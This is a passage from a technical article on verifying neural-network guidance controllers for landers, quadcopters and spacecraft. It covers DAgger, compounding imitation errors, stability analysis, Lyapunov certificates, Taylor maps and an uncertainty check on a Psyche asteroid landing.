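5. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the controller that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take over for a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. This helps because a poor first controller may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

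Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more of the person's laps, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data did not show what to do when stuck. A lander controller trained on millions of flawless descents also lacks examples of how to recover from a mistake.

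DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds (a number roughly proportional to *T*), at least one of its controllers makes almost as few mistakes in the states it reaches as the best single controller could have made on all the states collected. The proof requires the training error to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. The linear controllers in the racing test meet this condition, but neural networks do not, so a guidance network trained with DAgger still needs testing.

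In *Closing the gap*, Origer and Izzo (2024) applied DAgger to cloned guidance networks, with a solver as the expert. They kept the solver's answers only where the network's command was wrong by more than a set threshold. Some solver runs could add poor examples to the data by ending in a local optimum, a trajectory that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. For fuel-optimal landing, the solver often converged slowly and sometimes not at all. Origer and Izzo also had to give the new examples a tenth of the weight of the old ones, because otherwise the network lost accuracy on what it had already learned.

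### When commands are continuous

In Ross and Bagnell's bound, each command is either right or wrong. A network that chooses a thrust direction from a continuous range almost never matches the expert exactly, so its mistake rate is 1 and the bound becomes *T²*, which is useless because the total penalty can't exceed *T*.

The size of the error is a better measure for such commands, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a small error can still grow exponentially. They assume a stable system, in which disturbances die away quickly both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The expert's commands vary smoothly with the state and contain no randomness. The copy's commands must also vary smoothly, and any random noise in them must be the same in every state. The learner sees only the expert's runs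 and does not know the system's dynamics.

For every learning method that meets these conditions, there is a task where the error over *H* steps is at least proportional to 1.05*ᴴ* times the imitation error the best method could achieve. This growth continues up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. The factor 1.05*ᴴ* is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. In both, the expert's recorded runs stay on a line, so the data don't show how to respond to a sideways offset. Let *a* be the copy's response to such an offset. For one choice of the systems' constants, once the copy matches the expert along the line, each step multiplies the offset by 1.5 + *a* in the first system and by −0.875 + *a* in the second. The offset shrinks in the first system only if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second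 only if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, so any smooth copy makes the offset grow in at least one system. The best compromise makes it grow by 19 per cent per step, or about 5,400-fold after 50 steps.

In simulations of a task built on this idea, an ordinary network trained to copy an expert got worse at controlling the system during training, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Over long runs, random commands did better than all the learned controllers tested, because the stable system damped out the effects of the random commands. Sending commands in short batches, a common practice in robotics, stopped errors from growing exponentially for the same reason.

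A lander is not stable in this sense, since a velocity error persists until the engine corrects it. For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result: the error can double at every step, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses to copy the expert. Both results, however, depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Engineers know a lander's dynamics, at least to the extent that their simulator is accurate. They can use the simulator to reject any network that makes the closed loop unstable, which rules out the exponential growth. Plain cloning does not use this knowledge, because it fits commands one state at a time without simulating a flight, so the protection comes only from later tests or retraining.

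Simchowitz and colleagues also give conditions under which plain cloning is enough. The expert must stabilise the system, the imitation error must be small, and at every step after the first, the expert's states must be spread smoothly over a region with some width in every direction. The flight error is then at most the product of a constant, the number of steps and the total imitation error, plus a small term for states near the region's border. Designers of guidance networks can come close to meeting the spread condition early in a flight by generating varied enough trajectories.

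### Widening the data by running time backwards

ESA's researchers produce that variety by starting at the target and calculating backwards. A vertical lunar landing shows why this takes little computation. Ignoring the propellant burned, a 10,000-kilogram lander at full thrust slows by 2.78 metres per second every second. Ten seconds before touching down at zero speed, it was therefore 139 metres up and falling at 27.8 metres per second. If the engine was off for the previous ten seconds, the lander started at 336 metres, falling at 11.6 metres per second. Every state along this path is the start of a fuel-optimal landing with known commands. A 12-second burn gives another path, and neither calculation needs a solver.

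In the full problem, the costates at the end of the flight take the place of the burn length. Origer and Izzo multiplied the final costates of the nominal trajectory by random factors close to 1. They then adjusted one remaining quantity, which for the landing was the craft's final mass, so that the conditions for optimality still held, and integrated the state and costate equations backwards from the target. *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks* calls this "backward generation of optimal examples", and each new trajectory requires only one integration.

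Origer and Izzo generated 400,000 trajectories for an interplanetary transfer and 300,000 for a landing on the asteroid Psyche, each sampled at 100 points. Training succeeded only when they included trajectories far from the nominal one. For the landing, one bundle of trajectories covered the whole flight, a second covered only the last 80 per cent, and a third only the last 50 per cent.

The designer can't choose exactly where these trajectories begin, and any flaw in the nominal trajectory carries over to them. For the landing on comet 67P, Holt and colleagues could find only a locally optimal nominal trajectory, so they built the whole training set around it.

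The data are also narrowest near the target, because every trajectory ends at the same position and velocity. In the vertical example, all landings by a craft of a given mass follow the same curve of speed against height during the final burn, however long they coasted before it. These examples lie on a line, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, and do not meet the spread condition. This may be why the thrust direction from Origer and Izzo's network was usually least accurate in the last half-year of the 4.6-year transfer. They suspect a lack of training data for that stretch.

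### Retraining through the simulated flight

Origer and Izzo also used the known dynamics to correct the network. After ordinary cloning, they simulated a flight under the network's control for the duration of the optimal flight. They then adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared error between the final state and the target, without using the imitation error.

The difficulty is to work out how each parameter affects the end of the flight. Let *θ* stand for the network's parameters and *F(x, θ)* for the rate of change of the state under its control. The sensitivity of the state to the parameters, *∂x/∂θ*, follows its own equation:

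*d/dt(∂x/∂θ) = (∂F/∂x)(∂x/∂θ) + ∂F/∂θ*

The last term is the direct effect of a parameter on the current command. The term before it carries forward the effects of earlier commands, including how a changed state alters the network's later commands. A computer integrates this equation along with the flight to obtain the gradient of the final error, which shows how to adjust each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly and simulates the flight again. The transfer network has about 34,000 parameters and its state has six variables, so each flight involves roughly 206,000 sensitivities. Origer and Izzo therefore consider the method suitable only for small networks.

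On a single transfer, retraining cut the final position error from 1.24 million kilometres to about 3,000, and the velocity error from 90 metres per second to 0.5. On a single landing, the position error fell from 452 metres to 5.4, but the velocity error fell only from 0.9 metres per second to 0.5. They also retrained each network on 500 trajectories together and compared the result with DAgger:

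| Mission | Mean error at the target | Cut by retraining through the dynamics | Cut by DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Position | 70% | 14% |
| Transfer | Velocity | 70% | 28% |
| Landing | Position | 98% | 22% |
| Landing | Velocity | 40% | 15% |

The landing's velocity may have improved less than its position because of how the two errors are weighted. The method adds up squared errors, so if the position error is numerically much larger, reducing it does more to lower the total. Origer and Izzo note that a user can give some errors more weight, so a designer who cares most about touchdown speed could probably improve on the 40 per cent.

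Another likely reason the gain is smaller on 500 transfers than on one is that the same parameters can't make errors cancel equally well on 500 different flights. The method scores only the final state, so it can make errors along the way offset each other, like the pushes to the right and left in the opening example. It can do this almost perfectly on a single flight, but a cancellation that works for one starting point may fail for another some distance away.

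Retraining made the network much more accurate near the nominal trajectory, but the results don't show whether it also widened the region where the network is reliable. The 500 trajectories used for retraining and the 500 used for validation came from the same narrow bundle around the nominal trajectory, and the results include no start from outside it. The validation set was also used to choose which version of the network to keep, so it was not a fully independent test.

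The sideways-offset example suggests that a more accurate network would widen the region only a little. Cutting the network's basic error by 98 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.001 metres per second, reduces the resting offset from 50 centimetres to 1 centimetre. But it moves the tipping point only from 1.25 metres to just under 1.5, and only if the improvement carries over past the training edge. Extending the training data from 1 metre to 2, with no gain in accuracy, leaves the resting offset at 50 centimetres but moves the tipping point to 2.75 metres.

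DAgger may therefore be more useful than it appears from the table. The comparison measured the error at the target for flights that started near the nominal one, which is the same error that retraining through the dynamics minimises. DAgger adds examples in states that the network reaches by mistake, and those would matter most in flights that begin or drift further out. Finding out which method widens the reliable region would require flying the original network and both retrained ones from the same starts outside the bundle and counting how many of each network's flights reach the target.

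## A quadcopter network: stability at the target and along the way

Simulated flights show where a craft ends up only from the starting points tested. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2021), in *On the Stability Analysis of Deep Neural Network Representations*, used the equations of a quadcopter flown by a network to calculate how it responds to small disturbances, first at the target and then along a whole flight. The work first appeared in 2018 as *On the stability analysis of optimal state feedbacks*. The calculation at the target requires a craft that can stay there, which networks trained on optimal flights do not learn to do properly.

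### One state with many commands

Each optimal trajectory ends when the quadcopter reaches the target. A quadcopter that arrives from the left finishes with a different thrust and turn rate from one that descends from above. The training data therefore pair the target state with a different command for each trajectory, and no function of the state can match them all.

A network trained to reduce its squared error settles near the average of these commands. Suppose a one-kilogram quadcopter arrives at full thrust, 20 newtons, on half of the training flights and at minimum thrust, 1 newton, on the other half. The average is 10.5 newtons. Hovering takes 9.81 newtons, so at the target the network would accelerate the craft upwards at about 0.7 metres per second squared. If 60 per cent of the flights arrived at full thrust, the acceleration would be about 2.6 metres per second squared. The network's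 behaviour at the target therefore depends on the mix of trajectories in the data, which nobody chose to control that behaviour.

In their earlier landing study, Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo considered it impossible for their networks to learn to hover exactly at the target, yet three of the four vehicles hovered close to it. The quadcopter's thrust settled at about 9.81 newtons, which equals its weight, even after training on time-optimal flights that never use that thrust. This is probably because a fitted network's output changes continuously. The network commands high thrust when the craft is too low and low thrust when it is too high, so at some height in between the thrust equals the weight, and the craft drifts towards that height.

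The reaction-wheel spacecraft and the rocket also hovered, and their networks reduced thrust as propellant burned. The reaction-wheel craft was still hovering after its mass had dropped to a fraction of the smallest in the training data. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo take this as a sign that the network has in some way learned the dynamics. Feedback alone could also explain it, since a lighter craft rises a little and the network throttles back until the forces balance.

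The simple spacecraft oscillated because its network directly sets the engine's direction. That direction differs between training flights on arrival, and the average is probably not vertical, so the engine pushes the craft sideways whenever it nears the target.

Izzo and colleagues removed the conflict by giving the target state a single label, the command that makes the quadcopter hover. But a few millimetres away, the optimal command can still change sharply with the direction of approach, and the stability of the hover depends on how the network's command changes around the target.

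### Small disturbances at hover

The craft rests wherever *f(x, N(x)) = 0*. A trained network matches its labels only approximately, so this point usually lies slightly off the target, and a computer has to search for it. Let *δ* be a small displacement from the resting point. To a first approximation, it changes at the rate

*dδ/dt = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂x) δ*

The first term in the bracket is the effect of the displacement on the craft's motion when the command stays fixed. The second is the change in the network's command multiplied by the effect of that change on the motion. Software can compute *∂N/∂x* exactly because a network is a chain of simple functions.

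For a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, the state has five variables (two for position, two for velocity and one for tilt), so the bracket is a five-by-five matrix. Each of its five eigenvalues *λ* belongs to a pattern of displacement that changes with time as *exp(λt)*. The pattern dies away if the real part of *λ* is negative and grows if it is positive. It also oscillates if *λ* has an imaginary part. When all five real parts are negative, the craft returns to the target after any small enough disturbance.

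An invented controller for height alone shows the calculation. Let *z* be the height above the resting point and *v* the vertical velocity, and suppose that near hover the network accelerates the craft at *−4z − 5v*. The eigenvalues satisfy

*λ² + 5λ + 4 = 0*

and are −1 and −4 per second. Both are negative, so the hover is stable. A craft released at rest 1 metre too high is within 9 millimetres of its resting height after 5 seconds.

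### How much delay the hover tolerates

On a real craft, the command always comes late. The sensors need time to measure, the navigation software to estimate the state, the network to compute and the motors to change speed. If the total delay is *τ*, the command now depends on the state *τ* seconds ago, and the equation for the eigenvalues becomes

*λ² + (5λ + 4)exp(−λτ) = 0*

The equation now has infinitely many solutions, but we don't need them all to find the delay at which the hover becomes unstable. As *τ* increases from zero, the real part of the first eigenvalue to become unstable must change from negative to positive. When it reaches zero, the eigenvalue is purely imaginary, *λ = iω*. Substituting this and equating magnitudes gives *ω⁴ = 25ω² + 16*, so *ω* is 5.06 radians per second. Equating angles then gives *τ* = 0.28 seconds. At that delay, the craft bobs up and down forever,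 once every 1.2 seconds, and at longer delays the swings keep growing.

A controller that reacts faster tolerates less delay. If the acceleration is *−16z − 10v*, the eigenvalues double to −2 and −8 and the critical delay halves to 0.14 seconds. Doubling the eigenvalues again reduces it to 0.07 seconds.

Izzo and colleagues did this calculation for the full quadcopter with 27 networks of different architectures, trained on 200,000 optimal trajectories. All 27 were stable near hover. Their tolerance for delay varied widely and was not clearly related to how accurately they copied the optimal commands. The single-layer networks were the least accurate but tolerated a delay of about 0.14 seconds, while the others became unstable at roughly 0.02 to 0.09 seconds.

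Inaccuracy may have helped here. A network that fits the data poorly tends to smooth over steep changes in the optimal command, so it reacts more gently to a displacement, like the slower controllers in the example. An engineer who picks the network with the smallest imitation error could end up with one that needs the whole chain from sensor to motor to respond within about 20 milliseconds. The network itself takes only about 2 milliseconds on a small drone's processor. Most of the delay would come from the rest of the craft, which the training data leave out.

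The 27 stable hovers are a good result for this craft and this way of labelling the target, but Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, found that some networks with high test accuracy could not stabilise the system even close to its target. They designed architectures that guarantee local stability whatever the training produces, and tested them on an unstable fluid-like equation and on an unmanned aircraft that had to hold its altitude and course. One way to guarantee local stability is to replace the network's value and slope at the target with those of a simple linear controller already known to be stable.

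Either way, "close to the target" is not a defined distance. The sideways-offset craft from the earlier example is stable at its resting offset of 50 centimetres but is lost if it starts at 1.26 metres. Eigenvalues depend only on the slope at the resting point, so they can't show how far from that point a craft can start and still return to it.

### A polynomial for the whole flight

To study a complete flight, Izzo and colleagues used a *Taylor map*. They took one nominal flight and wrote the craft's later state as a polynomial in small changes to its starting state. For a single state variable with a starting change *d*, it has the form

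*x(t) = a₀ + a₁d + a₂d² + a₃d³ + …*

The coefficients depend on the time *t*. Software computes them by running every step of the simulation on polynomials instead of numbers, a technique called differential algebra. With five state variables and terms up to the fifth order, each polynomial has 252 coefficients. This technique requires the network's output to be smooth, with no kinks. Once the software has built the map, it can calculate where a slightly different start leads with a little arithmetic instead of a new simulation.

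A Taylor series generally works only within a certain distance of the point where it was computed. This distance is its *radius of convergence*. Adding more terms brings the polynomial as close as needed to the true flight inside the radius, but makes the answer worse outside it. The radius depends on how fast the coefficients *aₙ* grow, and equals the limit of *|aₙ|^(−1/n)* as *n* increases, where that limit exists.

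For a nominal flight of 4 metres, Izzo and colleagues estimated a radius of convergence of about 0.1, which corresponds to 10 centimetres in position, 10 centimetres per second in velocity and about 6 degrees of tilt. When they changed every state variable by 0.1 at once, the polynomial map broke down about 2 seconds into the flight. The quadcopter itself may well have reached its target, because a Taylor series can fail even where the function it approximates is smooth. For example, *1/(1 + d²)* is smooth everywhere, but its Taylor series around zero fails beyond *d* = 1.

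A computer can calculate only finitely many coefficients, so the radius it reports is an estimate. How far off this can be is easy to see for a craft whose offset *x*, in metres, follows

*dx/dt = −x + x²*

Steering reduces the offset *x* at the rate *x*, and the network's error increases it at the rate *x²*. The craft therefore returns to the target if it starts less than 1 metre away, and moves further and further away if it starts beyond that. The exact coefficients are *aₙ = exp(−t)(1 − exp(−t))ⁿ⁻¹*, which give a true radius of convergence of 1.007 metres after 5 seconds. An estimate from the fifth coefficient gives 2.7 metres, and one from the twentieth gives 1.3 metres, which is still too large. For a craft that starts at 1.5 metres, the fifth-order polynomial predicts an offset of 13 centimetres after 5 seconds, although under the exact equation the offset becomes infinite after 1.1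 seconds.

The radius also depends on when the map is evaluated, and a large radius at one time guarantees nothing about later times. In this example, the true radius after 1 second is 1.58 metres, which includes a craft that started at 1.2 metres, but that craft runs away 0.8 seconds later.

The quadcopter's radius is numerical evidence of this kind. It covers one nominal flight, up to one fixed time, with polynomial coefficients up to one order. A proof would require a guaranteed bound on all the omitted terms. The polynomial still gives information that random flights do not, because it describes a whole neighbourhood of starting states and its coefficients show which starting errors most affect the final state. Origer and colleagues later computed such polynomial maps to an event manifold instead of a fixed time.

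Engineers can also work around a small radius by cutting a large region into pieces and computing a separate polynomial for each. Wang, Armellin and colleagues (2025) did this to generate training data in *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations*. Software split their starting region automatically until every polynomial met a set accuracy. They then evaluated the polynomials to produce optimal trajectories for 10 million training samples.

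### What a Lyapunov function would prove

Control theorists have a way to cover a whole region and all future time without simulating any flight. They look for a function *V(x)* that acts like the height of a marble in a bowl. It must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path the craft can take. Such a function is called a *Lyapunov function*. A common version of the last condition asks for a minimum rate of fall:

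*dV/dt ≤ −γV*

with a positive number *γ*, the decay rate.

Suppose these conditions hold at every state where *V* is below some value *c*, and those states form a closed-off region around the target. A craft that starts in the region can never leave, because *V* would have to rise to *c*, and it only falls. If *γ* is constant, *V* shrinks at least as fast as *exp(−γt)*, so the craft also approaches the target at a known rate.

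The runaway example needs one line. Take *V = x²*. Then

*dV/dt = 2x(−x + x²) = −2x²(1 − x)*

which is negative for every *x* below 1 except zero. All starts between −1 and 1 metre therefore return, for all time and with no limit on the order of anything. Starts below −1 metre return too, but this *V* cannot prove it, because any level of *V* that includes them also includes the unsafe starts above 1 metre. A valid Lyapunov function often covers less than the region in which the controller works.

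Finding *V* is the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that, for ordinary systems, engineers usually design it by hand, often as a kind of energy. This is harder for fuel-optimal landers. *Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Feedback-Optimal Pinpoint Landings* (Mulekar, Cho and Bevilacqua, 2023) studied two landing problems and found that the standard candidate, a sum of squares, was too restrictive to assess their stability.

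A vertical lunar landing makes the difficulty plain. Let *V = h² + wv²*, where *h* is the height, *v* the upward velocity and *w* a positive weight that the engineer may choose. While the engine is off, gravity *g* is the only force, and

*dV/dt = 2v(h − wg)*

If the craft is falling, *v* is negative, and *V* decreases only if *h* is greater than *wg*. If it is still rising, *V* decreases only if *h* is less than *wg*. A fuel-optimal lander can coast at the same height in both situations, so whatever the choice of *w*, *V* increases in one of them, even though both end in a perfect landing. Adding a term that mixes height and velocity gives more freedom in choosing *V*, and a neural network gives much more.

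### Learned certificates for landing and docking

Mulekar and colleagues therefore trained a second network to serve as *V*. They then trained the guidance network and *V* together, so that the guidance network copied the optimal commands while also making *V* fall. In a related journal article, *Stable Optimal Feedback Control for Landers Based on Machine Learning* (2024), they started with a guidance network that already copied the optimal commands and added the stability condition afterwards, according to Wang and colleagues. As evidence, Mulekar and colleagues plotted the rate of change of *V* across parts of the state space and ran Monte Carlo tests, both of which examine only selected states.

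Wang and colleagues derived the steering from *V* itself, always pointing the thrust in the direction that makes *V* fall fastest. In their rendezvous task, a 30-kilogram spacecraft with a very weak electric thruster approaches a target in a circular orbit 500 kilometres up, over about four hours. From the network they can also calculate the smallest throttle setting that achieves the required decay in *V*. The engine can supply this thrust if the setting is 1 or less. The decay rate *γ* is a second output of the network, so it varies with the state.

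They built *V* as *(φ(x) − φ(xₑ))²*, where *φ* is the network's main output and *xₑ* is the target state. This makes *V* zero at the target and never negative. But *V* is also zero at any other state where *φ* has the same value as at the target, so the formula does not ensure that *V* is positive elsewhere, as they assume it does. With one output and four state variables, such states normally form a surface through the target, unless the target is a local maximum or minimum of *φ*. Training may well produce such a maximum or minimum, but the formula does not guarantee it.

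The results differed between the two objectives. For the fastest rendezvous, with the engine always at full throttle, the throttle needed to produce the decay that the certificate requires peaked at 0.92 on the flight examined. All 200 test flights from varied starts ended within 10 metres and 2 centimetres per second of the target. For the least fuel with a fixed arrival time, only 121 of 200 did, though the failures were mild, at most 50 metres and 5 centimetres per second off. On the fuel-optimal flight examined, the throttle needed sometimes exceeded 1, mostly near the target, so the engine could not produce the required decay there.

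Even if *V* never stops falling, the craft may not arrive on time. If *V* were the squared distance to the target, bringing a craft from 780 metres away to within 10 metres in four hours would take an average decay rate of at least 0.0006 per second. A slower decay can still satisfy the definition of stability, but the craft would arrive late.

All 400 starts also lay inside the ranges used for training, in a box covering about 0.4 per cent of the training region's volume. With 200 successes, the failure rate for the fastest rendezvous in that box is below about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These runs do not test the edge of the training region.

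Behaviour at the target was a problem here too. The software finds the thrust direction by dividing by the slope of *V*, which becomes tiny near the target, and the thrust began to flip back and forth. The craft stayed close to the target, but for an exact rendezvous Wang and colleagues suggest switching to a different guidance law once *V* is small enough.

### Checking a learned certificate

Training pushes *V* to satisfy its conditions at sampled states, but even 10 million samples leave gaps. A proof has to cover every state in a continuous region, which requires a different kind of program. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such program, describes the task for a simple oscillator. The user writes *V*, the controller and the dynamics as one chain of calculations, and the program tries to prove that *dV/dt* is negative wherever *V*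 is between two values, *c₁* and *c₂*.

To prove that *dV/dt* is negative, the program divides the states into blocks and calculates a number that *dV/dt* cannot exceed anywhere in each block. If this number is negative, so is *dV/dt* throughout the block. If not, the program splits the block and repeats the calculation on each piece. In the runaway example, for offsets from 0.1 to 0.9 metres, *−2x²(1 − x)* can never exceed −2 × 0.1² × (1 − 0.9), or −0.002, so a single block is enough. A quadcopter might need far more. Dividing each of five state variables into 100 slices would give 10 billion blocks, so good verifiers are designed to calculate tight bounds that make most of the splitting unnecessary. The same kind of bounding can also enclose the craft's reachable set.

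The lower value *c₁* is needed because *V* and *dV/dt* are both zero at the target, so no upper bound on *dV/dt* over a block containing the target can be strictly negative. The program therefore leaves out a small region around the target. The proof shows that the craft enters this region, and a separate argument, for instance from the eigenvalues, has to cover its behavior inside. The user must also confirm that the outer region, where *V* is below *c₂*, lies entirely within the states that the program checked. Otherwise the craft could leave through a part that the program did not check.

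Verification programs are now tested on a quadcopter much like the one that Izzo and colleagues studied. In the benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), they must prove that a learned *V* decreases under a network controller within randomly chosen rings between two values of *V*. To keep the calculation manageable, the benchmark replaces the quadcopter's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof applies only to the approximation. Extending the proof to the original equations would require bounding the approximation error at every state in the ring and showing that *V* still decreases in the worst case. On a real quadcopter, delays and wind would add further differences.

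## An asteroid landing checked against a written requirement

The quadcopter's Taylor map describes the craft at a fixed time after the start. Landing requirements usually concern a place instead, such as a certain height above the ground, and the craft may get there early or late. Origer and colleagues computed a map to such a place and used it to check a landing network for the asteroid Psyche against this requirement:

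- The network must bring the craft to 1 kilometre above the surface, within 5 metres.
- The craft's speed relative to the surface must then be at most 15 metres per second.
- It must meet the speed limit in at least 95 per cent of cases when its starting mass is uncertain by 5 per cent either way.

The craft has a nominal mass of 353 kilograms and an 80-newton engine. It starts about 110 kilometres from the landing site, moving at about 41 metres per second relative to the ground. Origer and colleagues trained the 2,500-parameter network to imitate 300,000 fuel-optimal landings, which they generated backwards from the target. They trained it to fly all the way to the site, but the requirement covers only the flight down to 1 kilometre.

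The speed limit leaves the craft room to stop. At full thrust the engine slows the craft by about 0.23 metres per second every second, and Psyche's gravity cancels roughly 0.07 of that. A craft coming straight down at 15 metres per second would therefore need about 700 of its last 1,000 metres to stop.

The height condition hardly tests the guidance. Its 5-metre allowance covers the error of a second network, which represents the surface 1 kilometre above Psyche. Origer and colleagues trained this network, which has only 56 parameters, because Psyche is too irregular for a simple formula to describe that surface. The network's output is positive above the surface, zero on it and negative below. Gravity will also eventually bring even a badly steered craft down through the surface, so the craft's speed on arrival is the main test of the guidance.

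### When the arrival time is unknown

A hypothetical example shows why an ordinary Taylor map can't answer that. A craft starts 1,500 metres above a boundary, falling at 20 metres per second, and its engine slows it by 0.1 metres per second every second. It reaches the boundary after 100 seconds, at 10 metres per second.

If the craft starts *d* metres higher, a map to the state at 100 seconds still gives a speed of 10 metres per second, because the engine has been braking for just as long. But a craft that starts 100 metres higher is still 100 metres above the boundary at that moment, and will have slowed further by the time it arrives.

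Let *s* be the number of seconds by which the craft is late. Its height above the boundary at that time is *d − 10s + 0.05s²*, which must be zero on arrival. Solving for *s* as a polynomial in *d* gives

*s = 0.1d + 0.00005d² + …*

The craft's speed on arrival is *10 − 0.1s*. Substituting the polynomial for *s* gives

*v = 10 − 0.01d − 0.000005d² − …*

Time no longer appears. For a start 100 metres higher, these terms give 8.95 metres per second, and the exact answer is 8.94.

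*Map inversion* turns height as a function of time into time as a function of the starting conditions. Physicists developed it for particle beams, and Origer and colleagues apply it to the full landing. They treat the flight time as one of the variables and compute one polynomial for the craft's state and another for the output of the 56-parameter network. They set that output to zero, invert its polynomial to find the arrival time, and substitute the result into the polynomial for the state. *Map inversion and event sensitivities*, a tutorial for heyoka, the open-source software they used, shows how to build such maps.

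The inversion works only if the craft's crossing speed at the surface is not zero. In the example, the first coefficient of *s* is 1 divided by the crossing speed of 10 metres per second. For a craft that barely grazes the surface, that coefficient becomes very large, and a tiny change in the starting conditions can greatly delay the arrival or prevent it.

### From a spread of masses to a spread of speeds

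The map gives the arrival velocity for any one starting mass, but the requirement covers all starting masses from about 335 to 370 kilograms. Origer and colleagues treat every mass in this range as equally likely and compute the mean and covariance of the arrival velocity, using a method from *Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties* (Acciarini, Lloyd and colleagues, 2024).

The method uses the fact that the mean of a polynomial is the sum of its coefficients, each multiplied by the mean of the matching power. If *d* is equally likely to have any value between *−w* and *w*, the mean of *dᵏ* is *wᵏ/(k + 1)* for even *k* and zero for odd *k*. In the invented example with *w* = 100 metres, the mean of *d²* is 3,333, so the mean arrival speed is

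*10 − 0.000005 × 3,333 = 9.98* metres per second.

The variance is the mean of *v²* minus the square of the mean of *v*. Here it is 0.33, so the standard deviation is 0.58 metres per second. The means of the powers depend only on how the starting errors are distributed, so an engineer can compute them once and reuse them for any spacecraft. Earlier versions of the method required the starting errors to be normally distributed.

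Leaving out the curved terms can cause large errors. Acciarini and colleagues mapped uncertain starting states on an orbit near the Moon to the point where the craft next crossed a chosen plane. Their relative error measure for the covariance was 2.40 with a first-order map and 0.011 with a second-order map. Adding three more orders barely improved it.

For Psyche, Origer and colleagues used polynomials up to the eighth order and compared the covariance with that from 20,000 simulated flights. The mean arrival velocity along the three axes is −7.98, 6.80 and −0.42 metres per second, with this covariance, in metres squared per second squared:

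| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2.46 | −1.91 | 0.03 |
| *y* | −1.91 | 1.48 | −0.03 |
| *z* | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.001 |

To estimate how often the arrival velocity would be within the limit, they assumed that it follows a normal distribution with this mean and covariance. They drew random velocities from this distribution and found that 98 per cent were within the limit, more than the required 95 per cent.

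### How much depends on the normal distribution

Readers can check the 98 per cent figure by hand from the published numbers. The mean velocity has a magnitude of 10.5 metres per second. The variance in that direction is 3.93, so the standard deviation is about 2 metres per second, and the limit of 15 lies 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 98.8 per cent of its values below that point. Random sampling or rounding down may explain the small difference.

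The covariance also shows that the arrival velocities lie almost on a straight line. The variances along the three axes sum to 3.94, of which 3.93 is along the direction of the mean velocity. Only the mass is uncertain, and each mass leads to exactly one arrival velocity, so the possible velocities form a single curve.

A normal distribution has infinite tails, whereas the masses are spread evenly between 335 and 370 kilograms. If speed varied linearly with mass, the speeds would also be spread evenly, between 7.1 and 13.9 metres per second, and every craft would meet the limit. The 1 or 2 per cent of failures would then come entirely from the tail that the normal distribution adds.

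That error would overstate the risk, but a similar error can understate it. With a limit of 13 metres per second, the normal distribution predicts that 10 per cent of arrivals are too fast, while the even spread gives 14 per cent.

The speed probably doesn't change exactly in proportion to the mass, so it's worth asking how bad the result could be. The mean and standard deviation allow quite different answers, depending on what else is known:

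| What is known besides the mean and standard deviation | Share of arrivals above 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to 16% |
| The speeds are normally distributed | 1.2% |
| The speed is a linear function of mass | None |
| The speed is a quadratic function of mass | Up to 4.6% |
| The speed is a cubic function of mass | Up to 6.4% |

The first row uses the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution. The last two rows give the worst quadratic and cubic curves that fit the published mean and standard deviation. A quadratic curve always meets the 95 per cent requirement, but a cubic one might not, so the mean and covariance alone don't establish that the network passes.

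The polynomial map contains the missing information. Because only one quantity is uncertain, an engineer can evaluate the polynomial across the full range of masses, from 335 to 370 kilograms, and find those at which the spacecraft arrives too fast, without assuming any distribution for the speeds. Counting the fast arrivals among the 20,000 simulated flights would also directly give the share that arrive too fast.

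When many quantities are uncertain, higher moments can help check whether a distribution is normal. Acciarini and colleagues suggest the third moment, which is zero for any symmetric distribution. But an even spread is also symmetric, so this check wouldn't have caught the problem here. The fourth moment would have, because when divided by the square of the variance, it is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for an even spread.

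Michelotti, Burnett and Topputo (2026), in *Analytical Confidence Boundaries for Non-Gaussian Uncertainty in Perturbed Spacecraft Dynamics*, use both moments to correct the region in which a spacecraft probably lies. Such regions are often banana-shaped, and an ellipsoid based on the mean and covariance can miss that shape. With a skewness of 0.5 (the third moment in units of the standard deviation cubed), their correction moves the end of a three-standard-deviation boundary by two-thirds of a standard deviation. They recommend this kind of method for distributions with a single peak and a simple shape. Origer and colleagues also note that better statistical tools and higher moments could replace their normal approximation.

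### An accurate description of a failed landing

Before using the polynomial, Origer and colleagues checked that the range of masses lies well inside its estimated radius of convergence. They then compared this radius with Monte Carlo tests. For each state variable separately, they drew 10,000 random changes up to some limit and confirmed that the network succeeded every time. On Psyche, success meant reaching the 1-kilometre surface at no more than 15 metres per second.

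The Monte Carlo limit was larger than the radius for every variable. Origer and colleagues argue that this must always be so. Inside the radius, the series converges to the craft's true state on the surface, which exists only if the craft reaches the surface. The radius therefore can't include starting conditions from which the craft misses the surface.

The invented craft shows where this argument works and where it doesn't. Its exact arrival speed is

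*v = √(100 − 0.2d)*

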